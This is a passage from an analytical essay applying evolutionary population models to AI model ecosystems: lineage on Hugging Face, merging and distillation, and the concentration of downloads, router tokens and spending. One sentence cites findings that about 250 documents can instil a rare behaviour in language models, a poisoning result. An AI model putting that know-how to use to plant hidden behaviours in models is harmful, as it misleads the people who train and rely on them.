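The first term covers copies that replace a living occupant, as in birth-death updating, and the second covers copies that fill a place already emptied by a death. If δ is zero, only the first term remains, and as δ grows the second comes to dominate. At δ = 0.2, individuals die at a fifth of the rate at which residents reproduce, and because half of all copies fail to survive, about two in seven replacements begin with a death.

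Dew and Overton applied this to a star in which every node can also send copies to itself. A leaf sends half its copies to the centre, and half of those survive, so a newcomer in a leaf reaches the centre at rate r/4. It dies at rate δ, and the centre refills its place. Its chance of reaching the centre before it dies is therefore r/(r + 4δ).

On a very large star, the formula for takeover reduces to this chance multiplied by the chance in a mixed population:

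(1 − 1/r) × r/(r + 4δ) = (r − 1)/(r + 4δ).

Subtracting the mixed population's 1 − 1/r gives the difference that they report:

−4δ(r − 1) / (r(r + 4δ)).

For r = 1.1 and δ = 0.2, this is −0.08/2.09, or about −0.038. A newcomer with a 10% advantage takes over in 9.1% of cases in the mixed population but only 5.3% on the star.

The formula holds when δ is much larger than 1/√N. Dew and Overton conclude that the star switches from amplifying to suppressing somewhere below 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 nodes and 0.01 for 10,000. They simulated stars of 4 to 50 nodes with r = 3, 10,000 times for each setting, and the switch always came below this bound. On a large enough star, even a very low death rate suppresses selection.

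The square root comes from two opposing effects: the star's r² effect, which shrinks as more leaves die by themselves, and the loss of newcomers that die before they can reach the centre. For a large star and a small advantage, the formulas imply that the two effects balance at δ = 1/√(8N), or about 0.035 for 100 nodes. At that value, only about one replacement in fifteen begins with a death.

Tkadlec and colleagues found that if any fixed share of steps follows the death-birth rule, however small, no family of graphs can keep the large star's r² effect. Small graphs can still improve a newcomer's chance when some steps are death-birth. On a star of ten nodes with r = 2, the newcomer's chance was slightly higher than in the mixed population when a fifth of the steps were death-birth (49.4% against 49.1%). When half were, it fell below 37%, against 47% in the mixed population.

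Dew and Overton's result covers only advantageous newcomers that are equally likely to start anywhere on a star whose links all run both ways. A one-way broadcast, such as a chat product's default, suppresses selection under either rule. The 4 in the formula depends on leaves sending half their copies to themselves.

The limit of one occupant per node may matter most. In Marrec and colleagues' model, individuals also die independently of births, yet a star of groups can still amplify selection. When a member of a group dies, the others can reproduce to replace it, so the centre does not automatically fill the vacancy. An app that uses only one model has no others to replace it from within.

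### Three tests for AI models

Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, consider whether researchers could infer a real population's mix of the two rules from its outcomes. They call this speculative, since it would require measured takeover probabilities on a known graph, and several mixes might fit the same data. For AI models, observing replacements directly should be easier, because providers announce retirement dates and routers count each model's traffic.

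Marrec and colleagues suggest that birth-death updating suits populations with so few resources that each birth causes a death, while death-birth updating suits those where a death frees a resource, such as light for plants. For AI models, the simplest test of which came first is when apps leave the old model. If they leave while the provider still serves it and has announced no plan to stop, a rival has displaced it, so the birth came first. If they stay until it is retired, the death came first.

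An app that moves after a provider announces a model's retirement, but before the model's last day, leaves a model that still works, though the coming retirement may be the reason. It is therefore useful to measure the share of users still on the model both at the announcement and on the last day. A provider may also retire a model because most users have already left. In that case, the retirement displaces few users, and counting retirements would exaggerate δ.

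It also matters whether other models can compete for the emptied place. Suppose the language tutor runs a version that its provider retires. If the provider redirects the tutor's requests to its own newer model, that model gets the place unopposed, as the centre of the star does. If the requests fail, the tutor's developer has to choose a replacement, and every suitable model on the router is a candidate. The replacement graph is then close to fully mixed, where the two rules give almost the same chances (9.1% and 9.0% for 100 apps), so frequent retirements would not suppress selection. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the provider's newer model gets the place after a retirement with how often developers pick it when they switch freely.

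The remaining test is whether quality affects copying or removal. If developers try a model because it did well on a benchmark, better models should win more of the apps that are switching. If they drop a model because it gives students wrong answers, better models should also keep their apps for longer. Both rules in this section let fitness act only on births. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, count up to eight possible processes when fitness can act on deaths too.

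Retirement can be a form of selection. Dew and Overton gave every type the same death rate, which fits a provider that retires models by age. If a provider retires its least accurate or least popular models first, δ differs between variants and the −0.038 figure no longer applies. Dew and Overton review research that compared six update rules on stars. It found the strongest amplification under birth-death updating with fitness acting on births, and the strongest suppression under the death-birth version of that rule. If quality mainly affects removal, the star's effect on AI models would therefore probably lie between the two columns of the table.

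## Who is copied from whom on model hubs

Stars, funnels and one-way broadcasts differ in the direction copies travel. Hugging Face has the largest public record of these directions, because anyone who uploads a derivative can name the model it came from. The record shows which models act as sources and which only receive copies, but it can't show how often models are replaced.

### From tags to family trees

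Laufer and colleagues collected the hub's data on all 1.86 million public models in July 2025. A fine-tuned model's tags include one that begins with "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent's name. Similar tags mark quantized copies, adapters (small trained add-ons to an unchanged model) and merges, which combine the weights of several models. Linking every model to its declared parents produces the family trees.

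Of the 146 derivatives in the 147-member tree of IBM's granite-3.1, 128 descend from two direct fine-tunes of the base model, one of which has far more offspring than the other. Most of the tree therefore inherits from one of these fine-tunes as well as from IBM's original, which puts its shape between a pure broadcast and a chain.

Laufer and colleagues compared trees by structural virality, a measure Goel and colleagues devised for content spreading online. It is the number of links between two members of a tree, averaged over all pairs. If all the derivatives in a tree of n models come straight from the base, any two of them are two links apart, and the average is 2(n − 1)/n. In a single chain, where each model has one offspring, the average is (n + 1)/3. A tree of 147 models could score from 1.99 to 49.3.

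Many trees on the hub have low scores, meaning most of their models derive directly from one base model. Others branch repeatedly, and some models are nearly 40 generations below their base. The longest chains are less certain, because the calculation followed only the first parent listed for each merged model.

Counts of close relatives also suggest a broadcast pattern, in which one parent has many fine-tunes. The fine-tuning links include 191,072 parent-child pairs and 40,922 grandparent-to-grandchild chains, but about 120 million sibling pairs. A few very popular parents account for much of the sibling count, since a model with 500 fine-tunes contributes 124,750 pairs.

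The pattern was similar in February 2026, when Wei, Kang and colleagues used data on 2.56 million models to reconstruct the links between parent models and their derivatives in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They found 682,785 links among 685,139 models. Only 29,286 of these models, about 4%, had both a parent and derivatives of their own.

For each of these intermediate models, Wei and colleagues counted the derivatives that appeared in the 90 days after its release. They took the number built on the model but not its parent, subtracted the number built on the parent but not the model, and divided by the total, including any built on both. The score ranges from −1, when all the derivatives are built on the parent alone, to 1, when all are built on the new model alone. The mean was −0.53, the distribution peaked near −1, and positive scores became common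 only among models with about 150 or more derivatives.

The score compares how many derivatives a model and its parent gain, so a new fine-tune that gains three while its famous parent gains 300 scores −0.98, even if it is the better model. Still, the scores show that a derivative rarely replaces its parent as the source of further copies.

### What derivatives inherit

Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble each other but that, oddly, siblings are more alike than parent and child. They got this result with six different measures, some of them applied to the models' written descriptions.

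Random mutation would usually make siblings less alike than parent and child. Suppose each child changes a trait with probability μ, independently of its siblings, and so matches its parent with probability 1 − μ. Two siblings match if neither changes or if both change in the same way, which has a probability of at most (1 − μ)² + μ². That is greater than 1 − μ only if μ is above one half. Siblings can therefore be more alike than parent and child only if most children change, and in the same direction, or if the changes cluster in certain families.

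Licences change infrequently but in a consistent direction. Among 320,065 links between parent and derivative, 14.98% joined models with different licences. At that rate, parent and child would have the same licence 85% of the time, and siblings would have the same licence at most 74.5% of the time unless the changes cluster. To measure the direction, Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran the same way. The best order accounted for 84% of the changes, and they would expect about half if changes had no preferred direction.

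Most of the licence changes are from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones, or to "copyleft" terms, which require derivatives to stay open. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often have Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which requires a copy of Google's agreement. The new label may breach the parent's terms, which still apply.

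Other traits also change in one direction:

- **Documentation:** A derivative's description is about half as long as its parent's, a loss of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have descriptions that contain "automatically generated" or the same words reversed.
- **Language:** Derivatives list fewer languages than their parents, and the changes run mostly towards English.
- **Task:** The task label changes on 23% of links, and 95% of those changes fit a single order.

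The automatic text appears in fine-tunes and adapters but not in merges or quantized copies, so it probably comes from training software. Software that gives thousands of derivatives the same labels could also explain much of the resemblance between siblings.

Directed change matters for the theory because it can spread a trait without selection. In the Moran process, copies are exact, so only chance or selection can spread a trait, but on the hub, copying can itself change the trait. Suppose 15% of links replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one and none reverse the change. After five generations, 56% of the models in an originally restrictive line would be permissive, even if no developer considered the licence when choosing a parent.

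Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement. They may well be right, but that pressure could affect which licence developers list rather than which models they copy. The trend is therefore weak evidence that permissive models have a relative fitness above 1.

Siblings' weights differ more from each other than from their parent's. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 language models from 16 families and found that fine-tunes of the same parent usually change its weights in nearly unrelated directions. If two changes are equally large and at right angles, the siblings are 1.41 times as far from each other as from the parent. The shared direction in the metadata may therefore be mostly in the labels, although models with quite different weight changes can still behave alike.

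Test scores give better evidence that abilities pass down from parent models to their children. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) predicted the benchmark results of up to 2,934 models from the hub, using a method that assumes parents and children perform similarly unless the data show otherwise. On some tasks, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by 7 to 10 percentage points over methods that ignored family links. The result shows that performance is heritable, but it does not show that prolific parents have prolific offspring, as Lewontin's condition requires.

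### A forest with many roots

Every arrow in the hub's record runs from an older model to a newer one. Fine-tuning produces a new file and leaves the parent unchanged. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that a parent's vulnerabilities can therefore spread to its children, but a child's can't spread to its parent.

The record has 61,386 base models, so it is nearly a forest with many roots, which in the theory no newcomer can take over. It is not a perfect forest because merges give some models more than one parent. Wei and colleagues found 29,362 separate groups of connected models, which would have 655,777 links in total if every model had at most one parent. The actual total is about 27,000 higher, so at least 4% of the links are to second or further parents.

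Individual model versions can't have return arrows, because a fixed file can't receive anything from models made later. Return arrows are possible only if we treat a whole family as one node. If Alibaba used what it learned from a popular fine-tune of one Qwen release to train the next, the fine-tune would have influenced the family it came from. The hub's record would probably miss this, since Wei and colleagues point out that even the step from Qwen2 to Qwen3 may not appear as a link.

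Whether a family of models can handle images can depend heavily on its root, the model with no recorded parent. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same data as Laufer and colleagues and reports that only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text models (0.218%) had tags for tasks combining images and text. About 60% of the models with such tags had no recorded parent. Among fine-tunes of image-and-text models, 65.9% kept the ability. Cebrian notes that many image-and-text models reuse a text model as a component, so some of the apparent roots probably have an unrecorded parent.

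The theory usually assumes that newcomers are equally likely to start anywhere in the graph, which is wrong for model hubs if most new abilities start at roots. A new ability in a popular root reaches many derivatives, but one that first appears in a fine-tune is usually not passed on, because most fine-tunes have no derivatives of their own.

### Possible return arrows

In the record for February 2026, 14,455 models were merges, about 2% of the total. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. The descendants of merged language models also had 30% more downloads, on average, than the descendants of their unmerged siblings. Developers may choose better models to merge, so merging may not have caused the difference.

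Experiments suggest that merging can help. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares it to sexual reproduction, which can bring together useful mutations from separate lines. When Gilestro merged language models with different specialities, the merged model outperformed every parent in repeated runs. But training a child model on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the benefit of having several parents, whereas keeping each parent's strongest contribution preserved it.

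A merge produces a new model downstream of its parents, so it connects branches while leaving the original base models as roots. Laufer and colleagues expected that more merging might eventually join nearly all models into one connected group. By February 2026 the largest group held 43.7% of the models in the record, counting models as connected regardless of which way the arrows point. Merging leads to an arrow from a derivative back to a company's base models only if the company uses a merged derivative to build its next one.

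Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can affect a base model more directly. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built an AI system, ModSleuth, to trace the models and datasets behind four well-documented releases. They found 1,060 dependencies in chains of up to eight links. The research model DR Tulu was trained partly on data that traces back to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B generated training examples for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 and judged answers during its training.

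These links run between families and can start from closed models that are not on the hub. A model that its developer trained from scratch appears as a root in the family tree, even if it learned a lot from a competitor's outputs. There are therefore probably fewer independent sources than the 61,386 roots in the tree. But not every dependency is a copy in the theory's sense. A model that writes training answers can pass on much of its behaviour, while one that only filters web pages passes on much less.

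Datasets can also carry a model's influence further than anyone tracks. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open datasets for the later stages of training rework older ones, sometimes by adding answers from stronger models. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) describes the resulting network of datasets as dense and largely undocumented. One dataset, open-instruct-v1, had a redundancy rate of 46% because it included a larger collection that already contained it. A derivative model's outputs could pass through several such datasets into the training data of a later base model.

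Copying through outputs is less exact than copying weights. In Gilestro's model, a child learns from n samples of its parent's output. On average, it keeps a fraction 1 − 1/n of its parent's diversity, measured as the chance that two samples differ, so rare abilities gradually vanish. Adding even a few real examples to each generation counteracts the loss, and ten are enough to hold diversity at about 95% of its level in real data.

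A derivative's outputs might influence a later base model even if they make up a tiny share of its training data. Gilestro cites an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to instil a rare behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the larger models were trained on twenty times more data.

Developers can also learn from derivatives without copying weights or data. A company might notice that a fine-tune has become popular for its long, careful answers and train its next release to write the same way. ModSleuth records methods that developers explicitly adopt from earlier work, but only if the developers disclose them.

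Marrec and colleagues' result implies that the hub could amplify selection as a star does only if more influence flowed towards base models than away from them. The 2026 studies show that influence can reach base models, but don't measure how much of it comes from those models' own derivatives. On present evidence, the hub looks much more like a set of broadcasts with some cross-links than an amplifying star.

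### Missing and false parents

All these counts depend on what uploaders declare. The parent field is optional, and Hugging Face doesn't verify it. In 2025, Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. Wei and colleagues could identify a parent for 29% in February 2026, even after searching several other fields. Some of the remaining models are new, but others are derivatives whose links are missing, so the record probably overstates the number of roots.

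Even when a model's parent is known, the hub may not record how the derivative was made. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of derivation were blank. They trained classifiers to fill the gaps from each model's tags and configuration file, which raised the number of chains with a known method from 31,795 to 131,788. The share of licence patterns with incompatible terms rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%, which suggests that such conflicts are not confined to the better-documented models.

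Some declared origins are false. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer may hide that a model derives from someone else's, or falsely claim to have made the parent of a successful model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. It also covers an unresolved dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. In 2025, an anonymous group reported that a statistical pattern in that model's weights had a correlation of 0.927 with the pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative.

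Researchers can recover many missing links from the weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes an early method that measures how far apart models' weights are, estimates which of two models came first, and finds the directed tree that fits best. Li and colleagues determine the direction by using a third relative. The weight changes that lead from a parent to its two children are nearly at right angles. The changes that lead from one child to the parent and to the sibling point in more similar directions, because both include undoing that child's own changes. The method therefore picks the model with the less similar directions as the parent. This was right in 95.3% of decisions, although the answers used to check it came from the hub's metadata.

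Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can also identify which models were combined in a merge. It samples the same positions in every model's weights, so it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. Because a merge is close to a weighted sum of its parents, the tool can solve for each parent's proportion. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. The tool also picked the right parent in all 13 test cases where that parent was among the candidates, though the sample is small.

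Ogawa and colleagues' method identifies a model's parent without access to the weights. It measures the probability a model assigns to the examples used in fine-tuning, because a child usually inherits its parent's higher probabilities for those examples. In 25 small trees they built to test it, the method found the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance in a tree of seven models. Users must know which tasks the models were trained on, but on a public hub they often don't.

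Weight comparisons can't detect distillation, because a distilled model need not start from the other model's weights. As these comparisons improve, they will mainly add arrows from base models to derivatives. Finding out how much derivatives influence base models in return will still depend largely on what developers disclose about their training data.

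## How concentrated downloads, paid use and app listings are

A family tree shows which models developers have copied, but not how much anyone uses the copies. Use can be concentrated in a few models, in the few developers who make them, or in the few platforms that deliver them. Concentration at one of these levels does not imply concentration at another. Hugging Face dominates the sharing of open weights but carries more than 3 million models, while a hundred small routers could all send most of their traffic to the same model.

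Only the concentration of models has a direct counterpart in the theory. Concentration is complete when a variant reaches fixation, meaning it holds every place. A platform is not a node, so its market share doesn't measure how many places any variant holds.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares. If three models run 60%, 30% and 10% of the language-tutoring apps in an app store, the HHI is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of competitors, here about 2.2. If each model ran a third of the apps, the HHI would be 1/3 and the effective number would be 3.

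The HHI is also the chance that two tutors picked at random run the same model, if the same tutor can be picked twice. Gilestro's measure of diversity, the chance that two samples differ, is therefore 1 minus an HHI.

If one company made the second and third models, the HHI for developers would be 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Adding two shares before squaring can only raise the total, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. The HHI for developers is therefore always at least as high as the HHI for models on the same data.

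The HHI squares each share, which makes small shares count for very little, so it depends mainly on the largest ones. Another common measure, the Gini coefficient, covers the whole distribution and runs from 0 (everyone has the same share) to 1 (one competitor has everything). The two measures can give opposite impressions. If 100 models share all downloads equally and another 9,900 have none, the HHI is 0.01, which indicates low concentration, while the Gini coefficient is 0.99, which indicates extreme inequality. On a hub full of unused uploads, the HHI is the better guide to how many models get a substantial share of downloads.

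### Downloads of open models

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of all downloads.

Even after this cleaning, old models had suspiciously high counts, because automatic software keeps downloading them. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M when its code is routinely tested. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download in their main rankings only if the model was less than a year old. This filter also excludes some genuine use, such as new downloads by a search engine that has relied on all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for three years, so the rankings are better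 evidence of which new models people adopt than of which models are in use.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues give two HHIs for 2021, around 0.3 and 0.6, one for developers and the other for countries. The 0.6 must be for countries, since grouping developers by country can't lower the index. An HHI of 0.3 is equivalent to just over three developers with equal shares of downloads.

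The decline began after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Thousands of people published adapted versions of it, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%. The HHI fell especially fast in early 2024. In 2025, it rose again for models, developers and countries, as DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of the downloads of recent models. Longpre and colleagues suggest a cycle in which a technical breakthrough spreads market power and the leaders of the next wave then concentrate it again. They may be right, but the data show only one fall and the start of one rise, which is limited evidence for a cycle.

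Even after the rise, the hub was not very concentrated. For models created in the year to August 2025, the shares of the ten leading developers imply an HHI of about 0.05, the same as if roughly 20 developers had equal shares. For individual models, the HHI was below 0.01, the same as if more than 100 models had equal shares. The most downloaded recent model, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8% of the downloads.

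*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds far more concentration on the same hub. It covers about 1,500 mainstream language models and excludes image generators and models that only turn text into numbers. By March 2026, the Qwen family had 942.1 million of the 2.04 billion recorded downloads, or 46%. In February 2026 alone, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, while eight other leading developers had 71.2 million combined. The HHI for those nine developers was about 0.5, the same as for a market split equally between two competitors.

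Longpre and colleagues put Qwen's share of recent downloads at only 4.6%. Qwen grew quickly in the months between the two studies, but much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Longpre and colleagues included all kinds of models and credited each download to whoever uploaded the file. Lambert and Brand counted every request for a model's files, so one user's repeated downloads are all counted.

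Even their narrower list mixes models that cannot do the same job. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's weights) account for about three quarters of the downloads. Qwen leads among these small models with 44% of downloads, while DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion parameters with 47%. An app built to run on a laptop can't replace a small model with one that large, so the two groups are largely separate populations, each with its own HHI.

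Lambert and Brand account for model size by comparing a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model 180 days after release. DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer downloads than the tenth-ranked model throughout.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. A company may download a model once and then answer millions of requests with it, and cloud services keep their own copies. Automatic tests inflate the counts for small models by downloading them repeatedly. Hugging Face's counts also exclude downloads from other hubs, such as ModelScope.

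Lambert and Brand argue that the distortions matter little, because other measures of use correlate strongly with downloads. This seems true of the broad shift from American to Chinese open models, but it is less true of individual developers. Meta was still second in cumulative downloads in March 2026, with 476 million, although its models had dropped out of the ten most used open models on OpenRouter by August 2025. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the tokens among OpenRouter's leading open models by January, without a matching rise in downloads.

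### Repackagers between developers and users

In Longpre and colleagues' rankings, lmstudio-community had the most downloads of any publisher of recent models on Hugging Face, with 16.4% compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. The group uploads other developers' models in formats ready for LM Studio, a desktop program for running models. Two similar groups are comfy, which prepares models for an image-making program, and mlx-community, which prepares them for Apple computers. Together the three had more than 22% of recent downloads.

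How concentrated the hub looks depends on whether downloads of repackaged models are credited to the uploader or the original developer. Suppose four AI companies and one repackager each have 20% of downloads, which gives an HHI of 0.20. If the repackager's downloads are split equally among the four companies' models and credited to those companies, each has 25% and the HHI is 0.25. Longpre and colleagues credited the original developers in their charts of market share over time and the uploaders in their ranking of leading accounts.

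Repackaging also splits one model into several entries. The ten most downloaded recent models include converted versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, listed separately from the originals. A user who switches from the original Qwen2.5 to a compressed copy is still using nearly the same model. The HHI for individual models therefore makes the hub look more diverse than it is.

A repackager isn't a central node in the replacement graph, because it can offer any number of models at once. It can still influence which new models people start using. Many people can run only a ready-made file, so they can't use a model that nobody has converted. If repackagers convert famous developers' releases first, those releases will spread faster even if they are no better than others. But anyone can upload a conversion, which probably limits how long a popular open model goes without one.

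### Tokens, requests and spending on routers

Use is much more concentrated among a few models on OpenRouter than on Hugging Face. A Chinese news story, 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), gives OpenRouter's figures for the week from 30 November to 6 December 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 handled 85.9 trillion of the 235 trillion tokens, or 37%, more than the next nine models combined. The HHI for models was about 0.15, roughly what it would be if six or seven models had equal shares, although OpenRouter offers hundreds.

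DeepSeek's lead is smaller when measured by requests instead of tokens. It received 30.6% of text requests that week, followed by OpenAI with 21.4% and Google with 17.6%. The HHI for developers was between 0.18 and 0.2, as concentrated as a market of five to six equal-sized developers. It had been slightly lower in the week of 19 October, at about 0.16, based on the shares OpenRouter published at the time.

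Token counts and request counts differ because AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps and send the model a growing record of their work at each one. In October 2026, the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person, according to OpenRouter. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. A ranking by tokens therefore mostly shows which models are used for long automated tasks.

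The choice of measure changes whether China or the United States leads. The seven Chinese models in the top ten handled 57.6% of all tokens in the first week of December, and the three American models handled 9%. But four American developers received 46.9% of requests, and four Chinese developers received 43.9%.

Spending favours the expensive closed models. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), a German-language report on the router's November figures, shows that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending on software implementation, the task on which customers spend most. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came second with 10.1%.

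Zhang and colleagues found that ten model versions took 88% of the router's paid revenue in the median week between February 2024 and October 2026. If the ten had equal shares, the HHI would be at least 0.077, equivalent to a market split equally among at most 13 versions. Unequal shares among the ten would raise the HHI and lower the equivalent number of versions. The study covers 358 versions, so most earned very little.

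Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a smaller router called AI Gateway. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Anthropic received 65% of spending on the router in July 2026 and processed 30% of the tokens. Anthropic's share alone gives an HHI for spending of at least 0.42. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that two months earlier, DeepSeek's share of tokens had jumped from under 1% to 17% in a single month while its share of spending stayed near 1%. A developer can therefore gain about a sixth of a router's tokens with almost no change in the concentration of spending.

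The table brings together the HHIs that the published shares imply. The ranges allow for the unknown sizes of the smaller competitors.

| Competitors | Measure | HHI | Effective number | Shares from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent models on Hugging Face, year to August 2025 | Downloads | Below 0.01 | More than 100 | Longpre and colleagues |
| Publishers of those models | Downloads | 0.05–0.06 | 18–22 | Longpre and colleagues |
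| Nine leading developers of open language models, February 2026 | Downloads | 0.48–0.57 | About 2 | Lambert and Brand |
| Models on OpenRouter, early December 2026 | Tokens | About 0.15 | 6–7 | 央广网 |
| Developers on OpenRouter, early December 2026 | Requests | 0.18–0.20 | 5–6 | 央广网 |
| Developers on Vercel's router, July 2026 | Spending | 0.42–0.55 | About 2 | Vercel |

Concentration on OpenRouter has fallen and risen again, much as it has on Hugging Face. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that two DeepSeek models handled more than half of all open-model tokens in late 2024. A year later, no open model had more than about 25%. By late November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had at least 43% of open-model tokens. The top model's share of all tokens has also risen, from 12% for Grok 4.1 Fast in the first week of December 2025 to 37% a year later.

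The leading model can be displaced even when the HHI is high. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna led in mid-September 2026, about a month before the current leader appeared. Tencent's Hy4 Flash, which had been among the top four, fell 65% in one week in early December, according to OpenRouter. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) reports that Google's share of combined customer spending on Google and Anthropic models rose by more than 10 percentage points in one week, to 51.5%, after the launch of Gemini 4 Neon. The average HHI could be the same whether one model held 37% of tokens all year or a different model held 37% each month, but the second case would have far more takeovers.

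### Apps and the models behind them

An app store can offer many apps that run on very few models. Suppose ten language-tutoring apps have equal numbers of users, so the HHI for apps is 0.1. If eight of them run on DeepSeek and two on Qwen, the HHI for models is 0.68. A store's download chart could reveal the first number but not the second, because a listing need not name the model. Model use can also be less concentrated than app use, when one dominant app spreads its requests over many models.

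In September 2026, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) put Hermes Agent, an open-source AI agent, first among apps with 1.61 trillion tokens. That was more than a third of the total for the top ten, and twice as much as the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Code. The HHI among the ten was 0.19, about what five apps of equal size would produce. The list includes only apps that agree to share their usage, and most of them are programming tools, so it is a poor guide to what ordinary phone users install.

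Revenue figures cover more of the market but combine apps with the models behind them. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, counted at least ten AI products with more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue and 50 with more than $100 million. The model companies' own APIs led the list. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* shows a more concentrated market. An 89% share implies an HHI of at least 0.4, even if the two companies split it equally. But that figure excludes established companies such as Google, and the two leaders earn money from their own apps as well as from selling models to other app makers.

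None of these sources measures concentration in Apple's App Store, Google Play or the app directories inside assistants such as ChatGPT. OpenRouter's figures are a poor substitute, because a programmer who can change models by editing one line is a very different customer from a student who installs a tutoring app and never sees the model's name.

High-volume workloads on Vercel's router use more than 30 different models on average, according to the company's *AI Gateway production index*. An app with such a workload can't be a single node in the replacement graph, because a node holds one model at a time.

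A single task within the app is a better choice of node. A tutoring app might use one model to correct grammar, another to hold conversations and a third to check for abuse. A new model could replace the grammar model without affecting the other two. In the theory's terms, the app is a group with several places, like the groups of microbes in Marrec and colleagues' model.

The concentration of apps also matters because chance has a larger effect in a small population. If five apps choose the model for all their users, N is only 5, and even a newcomer with r = 0.9 takes over a fully mixed population 16.0% of the time. Concentration among those who choose models therefore weakens selection, whether or not the models themselves are concentrated. If users pick the model inside the app, as many coding agents allow, N is much larger than the number of apps.

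### Multihoming, cloud marketplaces and direct sales

Many customers multihome, meaning they use several providers or platforms at once. In a16z's survey of corporate technology chiefs, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 78% had OpenAI models in production and 44% had Anthropic's. These figures add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the companies used both. OpenAI still received about 56% of the surveyed companies' spending on models, which alone puts the HHI at 0.31 or more. Anthropic leads on Vercel's router, but the survey covers large companies rather than web developers, and a16z, an investment firm, has a stake in OpenAI.

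Multihoming, or using several providers at once, makes it harder to tell whether a change in share is a replacement. When a company adds Anthropic and keeps OpenAI, OpenAI's share of that company's use may fall even though nothing has been replaced. This can't happen in the Moran process, where every copy replaces something. Multihoming could also make later replacements easier, since a company already connected to both providers can move a task between them with little work.

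When customers use several platforms, each platform has less control over which models those customers can reach. If OpenRouter dropped a model, a developer with an account at another router could still use it. Developers also have a growing number of alternatives to OpenRouter. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes routing as a standard feature of products such as the code editor Cursor and the data platform Databricks.

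OpenRouter is much larger than Vercel's router. The ten leading models on OpenRouter handled about 84 trillion tokens in one week of September 2026, while Vercel reported tens of trillions a month during the summer. Calculating a proper HHI for routers would require comparable token totals from all of them, including those built into other products.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to other developers' models through their cloud marketplaces, often to companies that already have a contract with them for computing services. The a16z survey combines these purchases with direct ones, so a company that buys Claude through Amazon counts as an Anthropic user. The survey therefore can't show how much model use goes through the marketplaces or whether one of them dominates.

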